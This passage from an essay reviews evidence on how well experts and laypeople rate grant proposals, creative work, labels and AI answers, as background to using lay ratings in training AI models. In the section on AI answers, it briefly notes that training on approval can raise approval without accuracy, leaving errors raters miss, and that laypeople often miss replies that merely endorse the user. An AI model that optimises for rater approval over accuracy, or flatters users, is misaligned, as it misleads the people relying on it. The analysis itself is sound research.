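Expertise explains very little of the disagreement between reviewers of the same proposal, even though an effect of nearly one point in ten seems large. Boudreau and colleagues expressed distance as a percentile, so its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an effect of 0.86 points over that range contributes a variance of 0.86²/12, or about 0.06. After the researchers removed the average differences between proposals and between evaluators, the scores still had a standard deviation of 1.7, which is a variance of about 2.9, so expertise accounts for roughly 2% of the remaining variance.

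The other two datasets give similar figures. When Gallo and colleagues added expertise to their model, the variance among scores for the same application fell by 2.4%. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that removing all constant leniency and severity from reviewers' scores, whatever its cause, would reduce disagreement at the Norwegian funders by about 0.009 points, or 1.5%. Severity can decide the outcome for a borderline application that is assigned to two specialists, but most disagreement arises because particular reviewers react differently to particular applications.

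Gallo and colleagues also compared pairs of reviewers directly, dividing the pairs at the median of self-rated expertise. They set a hypothetical funding threshold at the top 15% of applications.

| | Pairs with higher expertise | Pairs with lower expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two scores, top 15% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Average gap between the two scores, other 85% | 1.09 | 0.95 |
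| Agreement on whether to fund, top 15% | 33% | 35% |
| Agreement on whether to fund, other 85% | 82% | 81% |

The more expert pairs gave scores that were further apart in both groups of applications. For the weaker applications, the difference of 0.14 points is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance, but the difference for the top applications could easily be. Severity may be part of the reason, because the range of scores below the funding threshold is three times as wide as the range above it, which gives reviewers who score harshly more room to differ. Expertise made no real difference to the decision itself.

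### Whether experts are more accurate

Experts could still be the better judges even if they agree no more than other reviewers do. To show this, researchers would need to know which proposals were best, and grant review has no definitive measure of that. The later success of funded projects is an imperfect guide because nobody learns what the rejected ones would have achieved. Hesselberg and colleagues quote a research review that concluded that peer review is "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

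Boudreau and colleagues tried to get round the problem by comparing two rankings of the 150 proposals. One used the average of all the scores, about 14 for each proposal, and the other used only the score from the evaluator closest to the subject. A proposal's position differed by about 32 places on average between the two rankings, compared with 50 if the rankings were random. Much of the difference could be noise, because a single score is much noisier than an average of 14.

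The researchers therefore adjusted the closest evaluators' scores for each evaluator's general leniency and distance from the proposal. If the experts' ranking had differed from the group's only because of noise, this should have brought the two closer together. Among the better proposals, they moved further apart. Boudreau and colleagues take this as a sign that experts, unlike other evaluators, detect subtle differences between strong proposals. At most, the test shows that the experts were responding to something the larger group had missed. It can't show that they were right, because there was no independent measure of quality.

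Li's study of NIH committees comes closer to measuring accuracy, because it compared decisions with a measure of research quality that drew on later citations. According to Gallo and colleagues, Li found that when committees used what they knew about applicants through citation links, the correlation between funding decisions and quality increased by 30%. So familiarity may bring useful information as well as favouritism. But that information could be about the applicant's abilities as much as the proposal, and a rater judging an isolated piece of text would not have it.

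Some evidence also suggests that experts share errors. In the medical school's competition, evaluators gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, which the researchers identified by looking for pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in the published literature. The analysis covered 689 evaluator-proposal pairs, all for proposals from inside the university. The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel, mostly because of low scores for the most novel fifth. Evaluators close to the subject penalised novelty about as much as those far from it.

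Novel proposals may actually be worse on average, and the researchers randomised the evaluators but could not randomise novelty. But if the novel proposals were scored too low, neither hiring evaluators with closer expertise nor averaging over more evaluators would have corrected the scores.

### Practice with a funding scheme

Experience of reviewing seems to improve agreement more consistently than expertise in the subject does. Seeber and colleagues studied 158,377 evaluations from three of the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie schemes, which fund researchers' training and mobility. In all three, reviewers who had scored more proposals in earlier rounds of the same scheme gave scores closer to the average for each proposal. Experience from earlier rounds of the other schemes had no detectable effect.

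The benefit of reviewing experience builds up slowly. In the largest scheme, which awards individual fellowships, a typical score was 7.41 points from the proposal's average on a scale from 0 to 100. Each proposal that a reviewer had scored in earlier rounds reduced this gap by 0.017 points, so a reviewer who had scored 50 would be 0.85 points closer, or about 11%. Seeber and colleagues found no effect in a fourth programme, COST, but its reviewers had scored only about one earlier proposal each.

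The number of proposals each reviewer had in the current round also mattered. Disagreement among the fellowship reviewers rose until they had about eight proposals each and then fell, and the model predicts about 15% less disagreement for a reviewer with 28 proposals than for one with 18. Seeber and colleagues think that a larger workload leaves less time for each proposal but gives the reviewer more proposals to compare it with. They also describe an Australian experiment in which agreement improved substantially when each reviewer read a second proposal before scoring the first, a third before scoring the second, and so on.

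In this way, reviewers mostly learn what the scheme aims to fund, how good its proposals usually are and what scores other reviewers tend to give. This knowledge is specific to the scheme, which may be why experience of one scheme does not carry over to another. It does not require deeper knowledge of chemistry or economics, so people without subject expertise could also gain some of the benefit by rating enough items from the same source to learn what is usual there.

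Seeber and colleagues assume that the average score approximates the correct one. If that is wrong, experienced reviewers may merely be learning their colleagues' habits, including any errors those colleagues share. Selection could also contribute, because reviewers who return year after year may have been closer to the average from the start.

### Training and feedback

If reviewers can learn a scheme's standards by practice, they should also be able to learn them from training. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, tested an 11-minute video on how to use the NIH's nine-point scale, on which 1 is best. They recruited 75 public health professors and showed the video to a random group of them. All the participants then scored four short descriptions taken word for word from the NIH's definitions. For example, a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness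 should get a 5.

Participants who had seen the video chose the right number 74% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had not. Their inter-rater reliability was 0.89, compared with 0.61, although both estimates are very uncertain because there were only four items. Of the 75 participants, 46 had served on review panels, an average of 19 each. These reviewers believed they knew the scale much better than the novices did, but they were no more accurate, even when neither group had seen the video.

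This experiment tested how participants translate a verdict into a number. The descriptions told them how serious the weaknesses were, whereas a real reviewer has to find the weaknesses and decide whether they are moderate or major. Knowledge of the subject should help with both tasks. The four descriptions also covered most of the scale, from outstanding to fair, and such large differences between items raise the reliability figure. Sattler and colleagues call their results a best case.

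Attempts to improve reviews of real proposals have been less successful. Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021), in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, randomly divided 42 reviewers at Norway's Foundation Dam into two groups. Reviewers in one group each received two personal reports comparing their scores with the whole committee's. The other group received a single report with general information about the previous round. The researchers compared 2,398 pairs of reviews from before and after the feedback.

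On a ten-point scale, the average gap between two reviewers fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points in the group with personal feedback and from 2.0 to 1.8 in the other. The difference between these improvements could easily be due to chance. Afterwards, only about half the pairs in each group were within one point of each other. Both groups got feedback on how the committee's scores were distributed, so the trial can't show whether feedback is better than none. But the result fits the later finding that reviewers' consistent harshness or leniency causes little of the disagreement at Norwegian funders. A reviewer who learns that she is half a point harsher than her colleagues can correct that, but she still doesn't know which applications she has misjudged.

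Research on journals has been no more encouraging. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials with 616 journal reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, though results varied considerably between trials. In *Reviewer training for improving grant and journal peer review*, Hesselberg, Dalsbø and colleagues (2023) combined ten trials from both fields for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. They concluded that training may do little or nothing to improve reviews.

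Low agreement between reviewers is common in both grant and journal review. The feedback trial's report cites a meta-analysis of journal review that found an average ICC of 0.34 and an average kappa of 0.17, not much better than the single-reviewer figures for grants. Journal reviewers judge finished work, so the difficulty of predicting how a project will turn out can't fully explain the low agreement.

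### Degrees of expertise

On their own, these studies give premise 1 little support if reliability means agreement, and they mostly don't test it if reliability means accuracy. But they compare people who differ much less in expertise than a surgeon and a layperson do.

Gallo and colleagues asked reviewers to rate their own expertise on a scale where 1.0 to 1.9 means that the proposal is in the reviewer's specific area of active research. A rating of 2.0 to 2.9 means that it is in her general area and she could apply its techniques with little difficulty. A 5.0 means that she knows the subject only through extra reading and a general interest in science. Ninety percent of the reviewers rated themselves 2.0 or better. The least expert group contained 39 reviews, with ratings from 3.0 to 3.5. The "lower expertise" pairs in the table above therefore consist mostly of people who do research in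 the applicant's general area.

The medical school's experiment covered a wider range of knowledge, but its evaluators had an average of 101 publications each. Boudreau and colleagues state that they did not compare experts with laypeople. The panel members at the Norwegian funders were not an untrained comparison group either, because every funder tried to match reviewers or panels to each application's subject. The European schemes used software to match reviewers' expertise to proposals, and staff then checked the choices. Even the novices who watched the training video were professors. Foundation Dam is a partial exception because some reviewers in its feedback trial came from outside science, but the researchers did not report those reviewers' scores separately.

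A study can miss a large effect of expertise if its raters have similar levels of it. Suppose a rater needs to know what prothrombin time measures to judge the answer about clotting factors, and no further knowledge helps. If all clinicians know this, a comparison of blood specialists with other clinicians would find no difference in accuracy, and a researcher might conclude that expertise doesn't matter. A comparison of clinicians with laypeople on the same question could find a very large difference. The weak effects among qualified reviewers are therefore compatible with either a large or a small gap between reviewers and laypeople.

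The tendency for scores to rise as reviewers' expertise falls is also hard to extend to laypeople. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes one national funder's first round of applications, in which patients and other non-scientists appeared to score proposals more critically than the scientists did.

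## Experts and laypeople rating the same work

Premise 2 is that laypeople are worse raters than experts because they know less about the subject. To test this, studies must have real laypeople and experts rate the same items, and must measure agreement within each group and between the two.

Grant panels seem the obvious place to compare expert and lay ratings, since some funders appoint patients or members of the public to them. Researchers who study peer review seem to have paid these members little attention. The American Institute of Biological Sciences' *Our Bibliography of Peer Review Literature* sorts 369 articles into 23 categories, none of them for lay reviewers. At one funder, patients and other non-scientists appeared to score proposals more harshly than scientists did. But harsher scores need not change the ranking of proposals, and they don't show whether the lay members agreed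 with each other.

*Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) describes a field experiment with NASA in which a wide range of evaluators, 354 in all, assessed 101 robotic arm designs from an engineering competition. The experiment did not compare experts with laypeople, but evaluators from neighbouring fields rated the designs as both more novel and more feasible than specialists did. Evaluators whose expertise spanned several fields rated the designs higher for novelty but about the same for feasibility. This fits the finding by Boudreau and colleagues that people close to a subject are harsher, perhaps because they notice more faults. The researchers call the evaluators from neighbouring fields less rigorous, but those evaluators' higher feasibility ratings are mistaken only if the arms wouldn't work.

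### Poems and short stories

Research on creativity has compared experts with true laypeople much more often. In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the consensual assessment technique, in which experts rate a set of creative works without discussing them or being given a definition of creativity. According to Cseh and Jeffries in *A scattered CAT*, Amabile argued that experts in a field share an unspoken sense of what is creative. *Beyond New and Appropriate* (Kaufman and Baer, 2012) goes further and treats the collective opinion of a field's experts as the most valid judgement of creativity available at the time. This makes the experts' average the reference standard by definition, so these studies can measure agreement and severity but not accuracy.

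In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008), ten published poets and 106 college students rated the creativity of 205 very short science-fiction poems from 1 to 6. Other college students had written the poems in about ten minutes. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009), ten professional writers and 106 students rated short stories for creativity from 1 to 10. Both studies measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which applies to the average of a group's ratings and ignores constant differences in how harshly raters score.

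| | Poems | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the ten experts' average | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Reliability of an average of ten students | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Reliability of all the students' average | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Experts' mean rating | 3.09 | 4.50 |
| Students' mean rating | 4.47 | 4.79 |
| Correlation between experts' and students' averages | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Individual students were much less consistent than individual experts. On poems, the single-rater reliability, calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula, was about 0.33 for a poet and 0.12 for a student. On stories, it was about 0.55 for a writer and 0.10 for a student. Averaging over all the students made up for this, and on poems their average was more reliable than that of the ten poets.

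The students' and poets' ratings of the poems had a correlation of only 0.22. Random noise lowers a correlation, and dividing by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for it. The correction raises the correlation for poems only to 0.24, so even the average ratings of an unlimited number of students and poets would barely have agreed. For stories, the corrected correlation is 0.77. The students' ratings of poems therefore followed a pattern that most poets did not share.

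The poets also seem far more severe than the students, but this is doubtful because raters were asked to put roughly equal numbers of poems at each of the six levels, which would give both groups a mean of about 3.5. The published data also include a poem with an average student rating of 6.88, above the scale's maximum of 6. Some students may have used a different scale. That would distort the difference in means much more than the correlation, which doesn't change when a whole group's ratings shift or stretch. On stories, the experts were only slightly harsher.

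Kaufman and colleagues suggest that laypeople come closer to experts on fiction because more of them read it. Kaufman and Baer propose instead that laypeople do worst in fields like the hard sciences, where experts agree on what a person needs to know. The two creative-writing studies don't fit that idea very well, since experts agreed more about stories than about poems, and students were closer to the experts on stories. But both tasks come from the arts, so they are a weak test of a theory about how the arts and sciences differ.

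Results vary in other creative fields too. *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of children's musical compositions in which three groups of music teachers agreed with each other and with music theorists. Two groups of schoolchildren also agreed with each other, but their ratings did not correlate with the adults'. Three composers disagreed with each other too much for the researcher to use their ratings. In research on films, professional critics' ratings correlated at 0.43 with college students' ratings and at 0.72 with those of users of a film website.

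The University of Kansas's *Study finds common creativity assessment in education may not be completely valid* reports on Long and Wang's review of 84 studies. Judges were consistent about 70% of the time, and their consistency depended on the combination of field and expertise. Long warns that consistent ratings are not necessarily valid. This warning applies to the poets as well as the students, unless one accepts the poets' shared opinion as the standard for validity.

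### How many laypeople match one expert

Crowd workers do much better when they label ordinary text. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) paid workers on Mechanical Turk to repeat five labelling tasks that experts had already done. In one task, ten workers rated each of 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was. Six experts had rated the same headlines, and the researchers correlated each expert's ratings with the average of the other five. They then compared the workers with the experts in the same way.

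| Rating | One expert | One worker | Average of ten workers | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Positive or negative | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | more than 10 |

Over all seven ratings, four workers matched one expert on average. The exception for fear may only reflect the limit of ten workers. If one worker's ratings have a correlation of r with the experts' average, and any two workers' ratings have a correlation of c with each other, then the average of n workers has a correlation with the experts of

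r√(n / (1 + (n − 1)c)).

For fear, the figures for one worker and for ten imply that c is about 0.30, and the formula then predicts that 15 workers would match an expert. The same calculation gives seven workers for joy, which matches the published result, and eight for surprise, where the published result is nine. The correlation cannot exceed r/√c, about 0.77 for fear, however many workers there are.

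In the creative-writing studies, it took about a hundred students to match one professional writer at rating stories, but no number of students would match one poet at rating poems. From the published reliabilities, one writer's ratings should have a correlation of about 0.71 with the average of the other nine writers, and the students' average reached the same figure. One poet's ratings should have a correlation of about 0.52 with the average of the other nine poets, whereas the students' average could never get much above 0.22.

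The workers also did well on the other four tasks. Their average ratings of how similar two words are correlated at 0.952 with the published scores, about the same as in an earlier study with ten participants. When they judged whether one sentence followed from another, the majority was right 89.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 91% to 96% of the time. The majority matched the expert label for the order of two events in a text 94% of the time.

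The last task was to decide whether "president" meant the head of a company, the US president or the head of another country. The workers' majority vote differed from the expert label in only one of 177 examples. That sentence was about the Egyptian president, but the expert had labelled him the head of a company. The workers voted nine to one against that label, and they were right. Scoring them against the uncorrected label would have counted the expert's mistake as theirs.

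Snow and colleagues chose tasks they thought would come naturally to non-experts, so their results can't show how often laypeople would match experts in general. Expertise in these tasks also seems to have meant practice at labelling, since ordinary readers can already recognise a sad headline. A crowd that matches these experts on headlines might not match clinicians on the question about clotting factors.

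### Search results and the person who asked

The person who wrote a search topic may know something about it that training can't teach other judges. Researchers test search engines with collections of queries and documents, in which human judges have marked the documents relevant to each query. In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) compared three groups of judges. "Gold" judges were experts in the search task who had written the topics, "silver" judges were experts who had not written them, and "bronze" judges were neither experts nor topic authors.

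Agreement was low between all three groups. Gold and silver judges were both experts in the task, so ignorance of it can't explain why they disagreed. But a silver judge had to guess what the topic's author was hoping to find. Similarly, a chatbot user may know better than a specialist what she wanted from her own question, even if the specialist knows more about the subject.

Low agreement on individual documents did not greatly change the overall evaluation of the search engines. Bailey and colleagues found small but consistent differences in the engines' scores and rankings when the judges changed. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) describes a newer test in which two additional people judged the results for every topic in a well-known collection. The new judges also often disagreed with the original ones, but the engines' ranking remained stable.

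Rankings can change little even when judges often disagree, because each engine's score combines many judgements and random errors largely cancel, but errors from a shared preference don't. If bronze judges all favoured documents that repeated the query's words, engines that return such documents would gain on every topic. The consistent differences that Bailey and colleagues found may come from such preferences, so a crowd that ranks most engines correctly could still misrank two engines that differ in a feature the crowd likes.

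The 2025 study also estimated the score a person would get if evaluated as a search engine against the original judgements. The score was about 0.81, short of a perfect 1 because many queries are ambiguous. The best engines had already reached that level, so any further gain may mean only that an engine has learned the original judges' preferences.

### What makes the gap large or small

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) tried to explain why decision researchers and cognitive scientists had such different opinions of experts. Decision researchers mostly studied fields like clinical psychology and found that experts made many errors, while cognitive scientists mostly studied fields like physics and found that experts were highly skilled. Shanteau argued that both were right about the tasks they had studied. Experts do well when they judge stable things rather than human behaviour,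 which changes. It also helps when similar problems recur and are fairly predictable, when experts get feedback, and when they can divide the problem into parts and analyse it objectively.

His account explains when experts become good at a task, but the gap in accuracy is large only when laypeople do badly at it. Some tasks are easy for both groups, such as telling which president a sentence refers to. At the other extreme, if nobody can predict an outcome, knowing the subject gives experts little advantage. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* therefore predicts that the gap will be largest on moderately structured problems. In an experiment with such a problem, experts used fewer pieces of information than novices but chose more informative ones. Their judgements were more accurate and agreed more closely with one another.

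On tasks with a right answer, the gap in accuracy between experts and laypeople can be almost zero or very large. It depends on how much of the necessary information an ordinary reader already has or can find in the text. The sentence about the Egyptian president contains everything a reader needs. The question about clotting factors also has a definite answer, but a layperson can't check it without knowing what the patient's test result means.

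Feedback helps experts only if it is informative. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, people learn from experience when feedback is immediate and accurate and the task is predictable enough to learn from. Chess meets these conditions. Kahneman and Klein (2009) cite an estimate that chess masters learn to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which takes strong players about a decade of serious play. Poets get their feedback largely from editors and other poets, who can teach them the field's standards but can't show that those standards are correct. Such feedback could make experts agree with each other, and disagree with the public, without making them more accurate.

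Laypeople may be able to learn such standards quickly when the task is narrow. Dollinger and Shafran (2005), in *Note on Consensual Assessment Technique in Creativity Research*, had five artists and five psychologists rate drawings by university students. The psychologists first looked at 16 example drawings from an earlier study to calibrate their ratings to those of that study's expert judges. Kaufman, Baer and Cole report that the psychologists' average ratings then correlated with the artists' at 0.87 for drawing quality and 0.90 for overall creativity.

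For comparison, in one of Amabile's early studies, psychologists' ratings of children's collages had a correlation of only 0.44 with artists' ratings, and the psychologists had no such preparation. But the collages were a different task, and Dollinger and Shafran did not include untrained raters, who might have done just as well on the drawings. Calibration also requires experts to rate the examples.

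In *The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions*, Mutter and Hübner (2024) asked people to make pictures from simple shapes and later asked a similar group to rate them. Experts and non-experts largely agreed about which pictures were beautiful, but experts were better at judging creativity. A symmetrical picture may please almost anyone, but recognising an original one requires knowing what others have already made. However, participants rated their own expertise and many were students, so the difference in expertise between the two groups may have been fairly small.

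In a 2013 study, Kaufman and colleagues asked 15 professional engineers, 31 first-year engineering students and 274 psychology students to rate pictures of five mousetraps on several criteria. The psychology students' average ratings of whether a trap would work had a correlation of 0.79 with the engineers'. For novelty, their correlation with the engineers was close to zero, while the engineering students' was 0.71. Neither group of students agreed with the engineers about whether a design opened up new ways of thinking about the problem. This pattern makes sense if judging novelty requires some knowledge of existing designs, while anyone can picture a trap closing on a mouse. But with only five mousetraps, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The raters saw only pictures, so even the engineers' opinions about which traps would work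 were untested.

### A general loss or a loss on certain tasks

The best evidence that laypeople are less reliable in general comes from individual raters. On all seven headline ratings, a single worker agreed with the experts less than another expert did. Small panels of students were far less consistent than expert panels of the same size on both poems and stories. Kaufman and colleagues describe similar results for flower designs, where laypeople also distinguished less clearly between designs. When laypeople did match experts, the researchers had usually averaged many ratings or picked an easy task. A developer who collects only one rating for each AI answer doesn't benefit from averaging.

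The counterargument is that the loss varies too much between tasks for a general weakness to explain it. One worker was nearly as good as one expert at rating anger but much worse at rating fear. The creative-writing studies are stronger evidence because the same students apparently rated both the poems and the stories. Both articles describe 25 men and 81 women with a mean age of 21.17. These students were about equally inconsistent on the two tasks, but their average ratings were fairly close to the experts' for stories and far from them for poems.

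The evidence supports the view that individual laypeople generally have lower inter-rater reliability than experts, but how much less they agree with experts depends heavily on the task. Averaging laypeople's ratings can make them more reliable, but it can't bring them into line with experts' ratings when laypeople share a standard that experts reject, as they apparently did with the poems. Such a standard would be a shared error on a question with a right answer, but for a poem it may just be a different taste. Kaufman and colleagues accept that popular awards can be a better guide than expert ones to what audiences enjoy.

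The general loss could also have causes other than lack of knowledge. The students took part for course credit, and each had over 200 poems to read twice. Four of them rated so few that the researchers excluded them, while the poets rated every poem. In Kaufman and colleagues' 2013 study, 41 people with some relevant background rated the same stories for a small payment. Ten of them were training to be elementary school teachers and were not English majors. Their average ratings correlated at 0.80 with those of the professional writers, compared with 0.56 for a typical random panel of ten students.

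The trainee teachers had some experience reading and grading pupils' work, which may have helped. But they had little formal training in fiction, and they may have taken more care because they were paid or because judging pupils' writing would be their job. Kaufman and colleagues did not vary pay or effort separately from experience, so their study can't separate these explanations. If care made the difference, teaching the students more about fiction would have done little to make them consistent, and premise 2 would be wrong about that part of the gap.

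## Non-experts rating AI answers without help

Everyone in those studies judged work by people. Premise 3 is that rating an AI answer is similar enough for the findings to apply. Some of the differences between the two tasks should make laypeople worse raters than the earlier studies suggest, and others should make them better.

### How AI answers differ from proposals

Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so laypeople lose a clue that human writing can give them. Grant applicants who don't know their subject well, for example, may misuse terms or skip a step, and even a lay reader can sometimes notice. Experts can still judge the content, so fluency should widen the gap in accuracy between experts and laypeople. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed online participants short answers to medical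 questions, some from doctors and some from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Participants found the AI's inaccurate answers as easy to understand as its accurate ones, and slightly easier than the doctors'.

Applicants also learn what reviewers like, but developers can fit a model to a huge number of ratings. Training on human approval can raise approval without raising accuracy. If most ratings came from laypeople, the mistakes that remain after training will tend to be ones laypeople don't notice, which again widens the gap. Expert ratings could narrow it, because the remaining mistakes would be ones that experts miss too.

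There is some evidence that models' preferences are closer to those of laypeople than to those of specialists. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compared an AI judge's verdicts in dietetics and mental health with those of both groups. Laypeople agreed with the judge 80% of the time in both fields, more often than specialists did. When the researchers told the model to judge as an expert, its agreement with specialists rose and its agreement with laypeople fell to 76%. But the answers a model prefers as a judge may differ from the answers it writes.

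Raters often only have to say which of two answers is better, whereas grant reviewers usually score each proposal separately. This should narrow the gap between experts and non-experts, because a rater who is harsh on everything still picks the same winner, and anyone may be able to see a large difference in quality. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator assessed answers about drug treatment from doctors and a chatbot. All three preferred the doctors' answers in at least 97% of 70 cases, and their preferences had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94. Alpha was only 0.49 for whether an answer contained factual errors. The comparison was easy because the chatbot was clearly worse. A choice between two similar models could depend on factual errors, which these evaluators agreed about much less.

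A rater can also check many AI answers by running the code, redoing the arithmetic or looking up a fact, whereas a grant reviewer can't check the results of research that hasn't been done yet. Checking should narrow the gap in accuracy, but only if the rater has time and knows what to look for. A layperson who looked up every term in the model's answer about clotting factors might still not look up prothrombin time, because the answer omitted it.

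Finally, crowd workers may defer to an AI system because they assume it knows more than they do, though the evidence for this is weak. Such deference should widen the gap, because expert reviewers, whom funders appoint for their judgement, have more reason to trust their own opinion. Shekar and colleagues told some participants that a doctor had written the answers and others that an AI had. Most ratings hardly changed, and participants trusted accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them.

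Nobody has measured the relative sizes of these effects, so the evidence for premise 3 has to come from studies in which people rated actual AI answers.

### Emotional support

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) compared how experts, laypeople and AI judges assessed replies to people in distress. They had GPT-5.6 reply to each of nearly 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. They then measured how much the replies soothed (comforted the user), reframed (offered another way to see the situation) and endorsed (agreed with the user's view of what happened or who was to blame). Both the friend and therapist replies soothed more than the default ones. The friend replies also endorsed more and reframed less than the default, while the therapist replies endorsed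 less and reframed more.

Two clinically trained annotators rated 60 of the replies without knowing which instructions the model had received. On Prolific, 94 American adults used a simplified version of the same form. Each rated the three replies to one post, so about three people rated each reply.

| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
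| One layperson with another (ICC) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Laypeople's average with experts' average (kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Cases both experts marked that most lay raters also marked | 86% | 67% | 60% |

These kappas give more weight to larger differences in scores, which makes them roughly comparable to ICCs. Individual experts were far more consistent than individual laypeople on all three qualities. Even the experts had trouble rating endorsing consistently, and their 0.40 is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64).

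The laypeople rated inconsistently, but they seem to have had a similar idea to the experts' of what they were rating. The earlier correction for noise, which left students and poets barely in agreement about poems, shows much stronger agreement here. If we treat the kappas between the two groups' averages as correlations and assume three lay raters per reply, the corrected figures are about 0.76 for soothing and 0.78 for reframing. For endorsing, the two averages already agree as well as could be expected from such noisy ratings. These are rough estimates from few replies, but they suggest that averaging over more laypeople would bring the ratings closer to the experts'.

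Some of the inconsistency may also come from lack of practice. Each layperson rated three replies, while each expert rated 60. Among grant reviewers, those who had scored more proposals for the same scheme agreed more closely.

Chi and colleagues emphasise what the laypeople missed. The lay majority found 18 of the 30 cases where both experts marked endorsing behaviour, and reported endorsing in only 14% of the cases where both experts saw none. The laypeople were therefore more likely to miss endorsing than to report it wrongly, and a larger crowd with the same tendency could still miss it. But with only 30 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%, so the study can't show that endorsing is harder to notice than reframing.

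Laypeople gave the friend's replies an average helpfulness rating of 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the therapist's 2.78. They correctly guessed which instructions the model had received 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, so they noticed some difference in style. A developer who trained a model on these helpfulness ratings would have little reason to favor replies that question the user's version of events over replies that accept it.

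Whether that is a failure depends on the case, since agreeing with the user is right when she has been treated badly. The researchers did not measure how either kind of reply affected the people who received it. The raters were also judging replies to strangers, and someone in distress might notice different things.

Two AI judges, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the experts' average more closely than the laypeople did, with kappas from 0.63 to 0.72. For endorsing, these kappas are higher than the kappa between the two experts. This doesn't mean the AI judges are better than an expert, because an average of two experts is less noisy than either one and so is easier to agree with.

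Experts also agree with each other more than laypeople do when the replies were written by people, at least when judging empathic communication. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) used 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three communication experts agreed with each other more than crowd workers did, with a median kappa of 0.58 across 21 questions about the replies. The experts agreed most on things they could point to in the text, such as whether the supporter gave advice, and least on whether the supporter had understood.

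### Research plans and medical advice

Experts showed no such advantage in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, by Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026). The researchers tested a package of instructions and tools for AI research agents made by the company they work for. Six models, with and without this package, produced 21 plans for predicting which lung cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. Two experts scored every plan from 1 to 7, and each plan also got scores from two of four non-expert reviewers. The single-rater ICC for quality was −0.15 for the experts and 0.11 for the non-experts.

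With 21 plans and two scores per plan from each group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The experts' scores were also fairly close, differing by 0.67 points on average. Their ICC was low because the plans were so similar that the experts' average scores for plans of the same type had a standard deviation of only about half a point. The same range restriction affected mock reviews of proposals the NIH had already funded.

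The "non-experts" also had experience of medicine or biomedical research and lacked only the specialist knowledge. The study is therefore more like the comparisons of reviewers with different degrees of expertise than a comparison of experts with laypeople. Its result fits those comparisons, in which expertise closer to the subject improved agreement little or not at all.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate 90 answers, which three AI models had given to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The raters didn't know which model had written each answer. The physicians' average ratings had a reliability of 0.49 and the laypeople's 0.50, but it took twice as many laypeople to reach that level. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single physician had a reliability of about 0.16 and a single layperson about 0.09, both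 too low to be much use.

The two groups also answered different questions. Physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and completeness, while laypeople rated whether the answer gave clear steps to take, how easy it was to understand and how trustworthy it sounded.

| Average rating (1–5) | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
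| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Laypeople: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Laypeople gave the models similar scores for trustworthiness (3.98 for ChatGPT and 3.91 for Claude), which fits Afolabi and colleagues' conclusion that they hardly distinguished between the models. Their other ratings did differ. They ranked the models in the same order as the physicians did for accuracy when judging whether an answer gave them clear steps, but reversed that order when judging ease of understanding. A developer could therefore get nearly opposite results from the same laypeople by changing the question, and asking which answer is easier to read would have favored the least accurate model in this case.

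### Accepting wrong answers

To measure accuracy, researchers need answers that they already know to be correct or incorrect.

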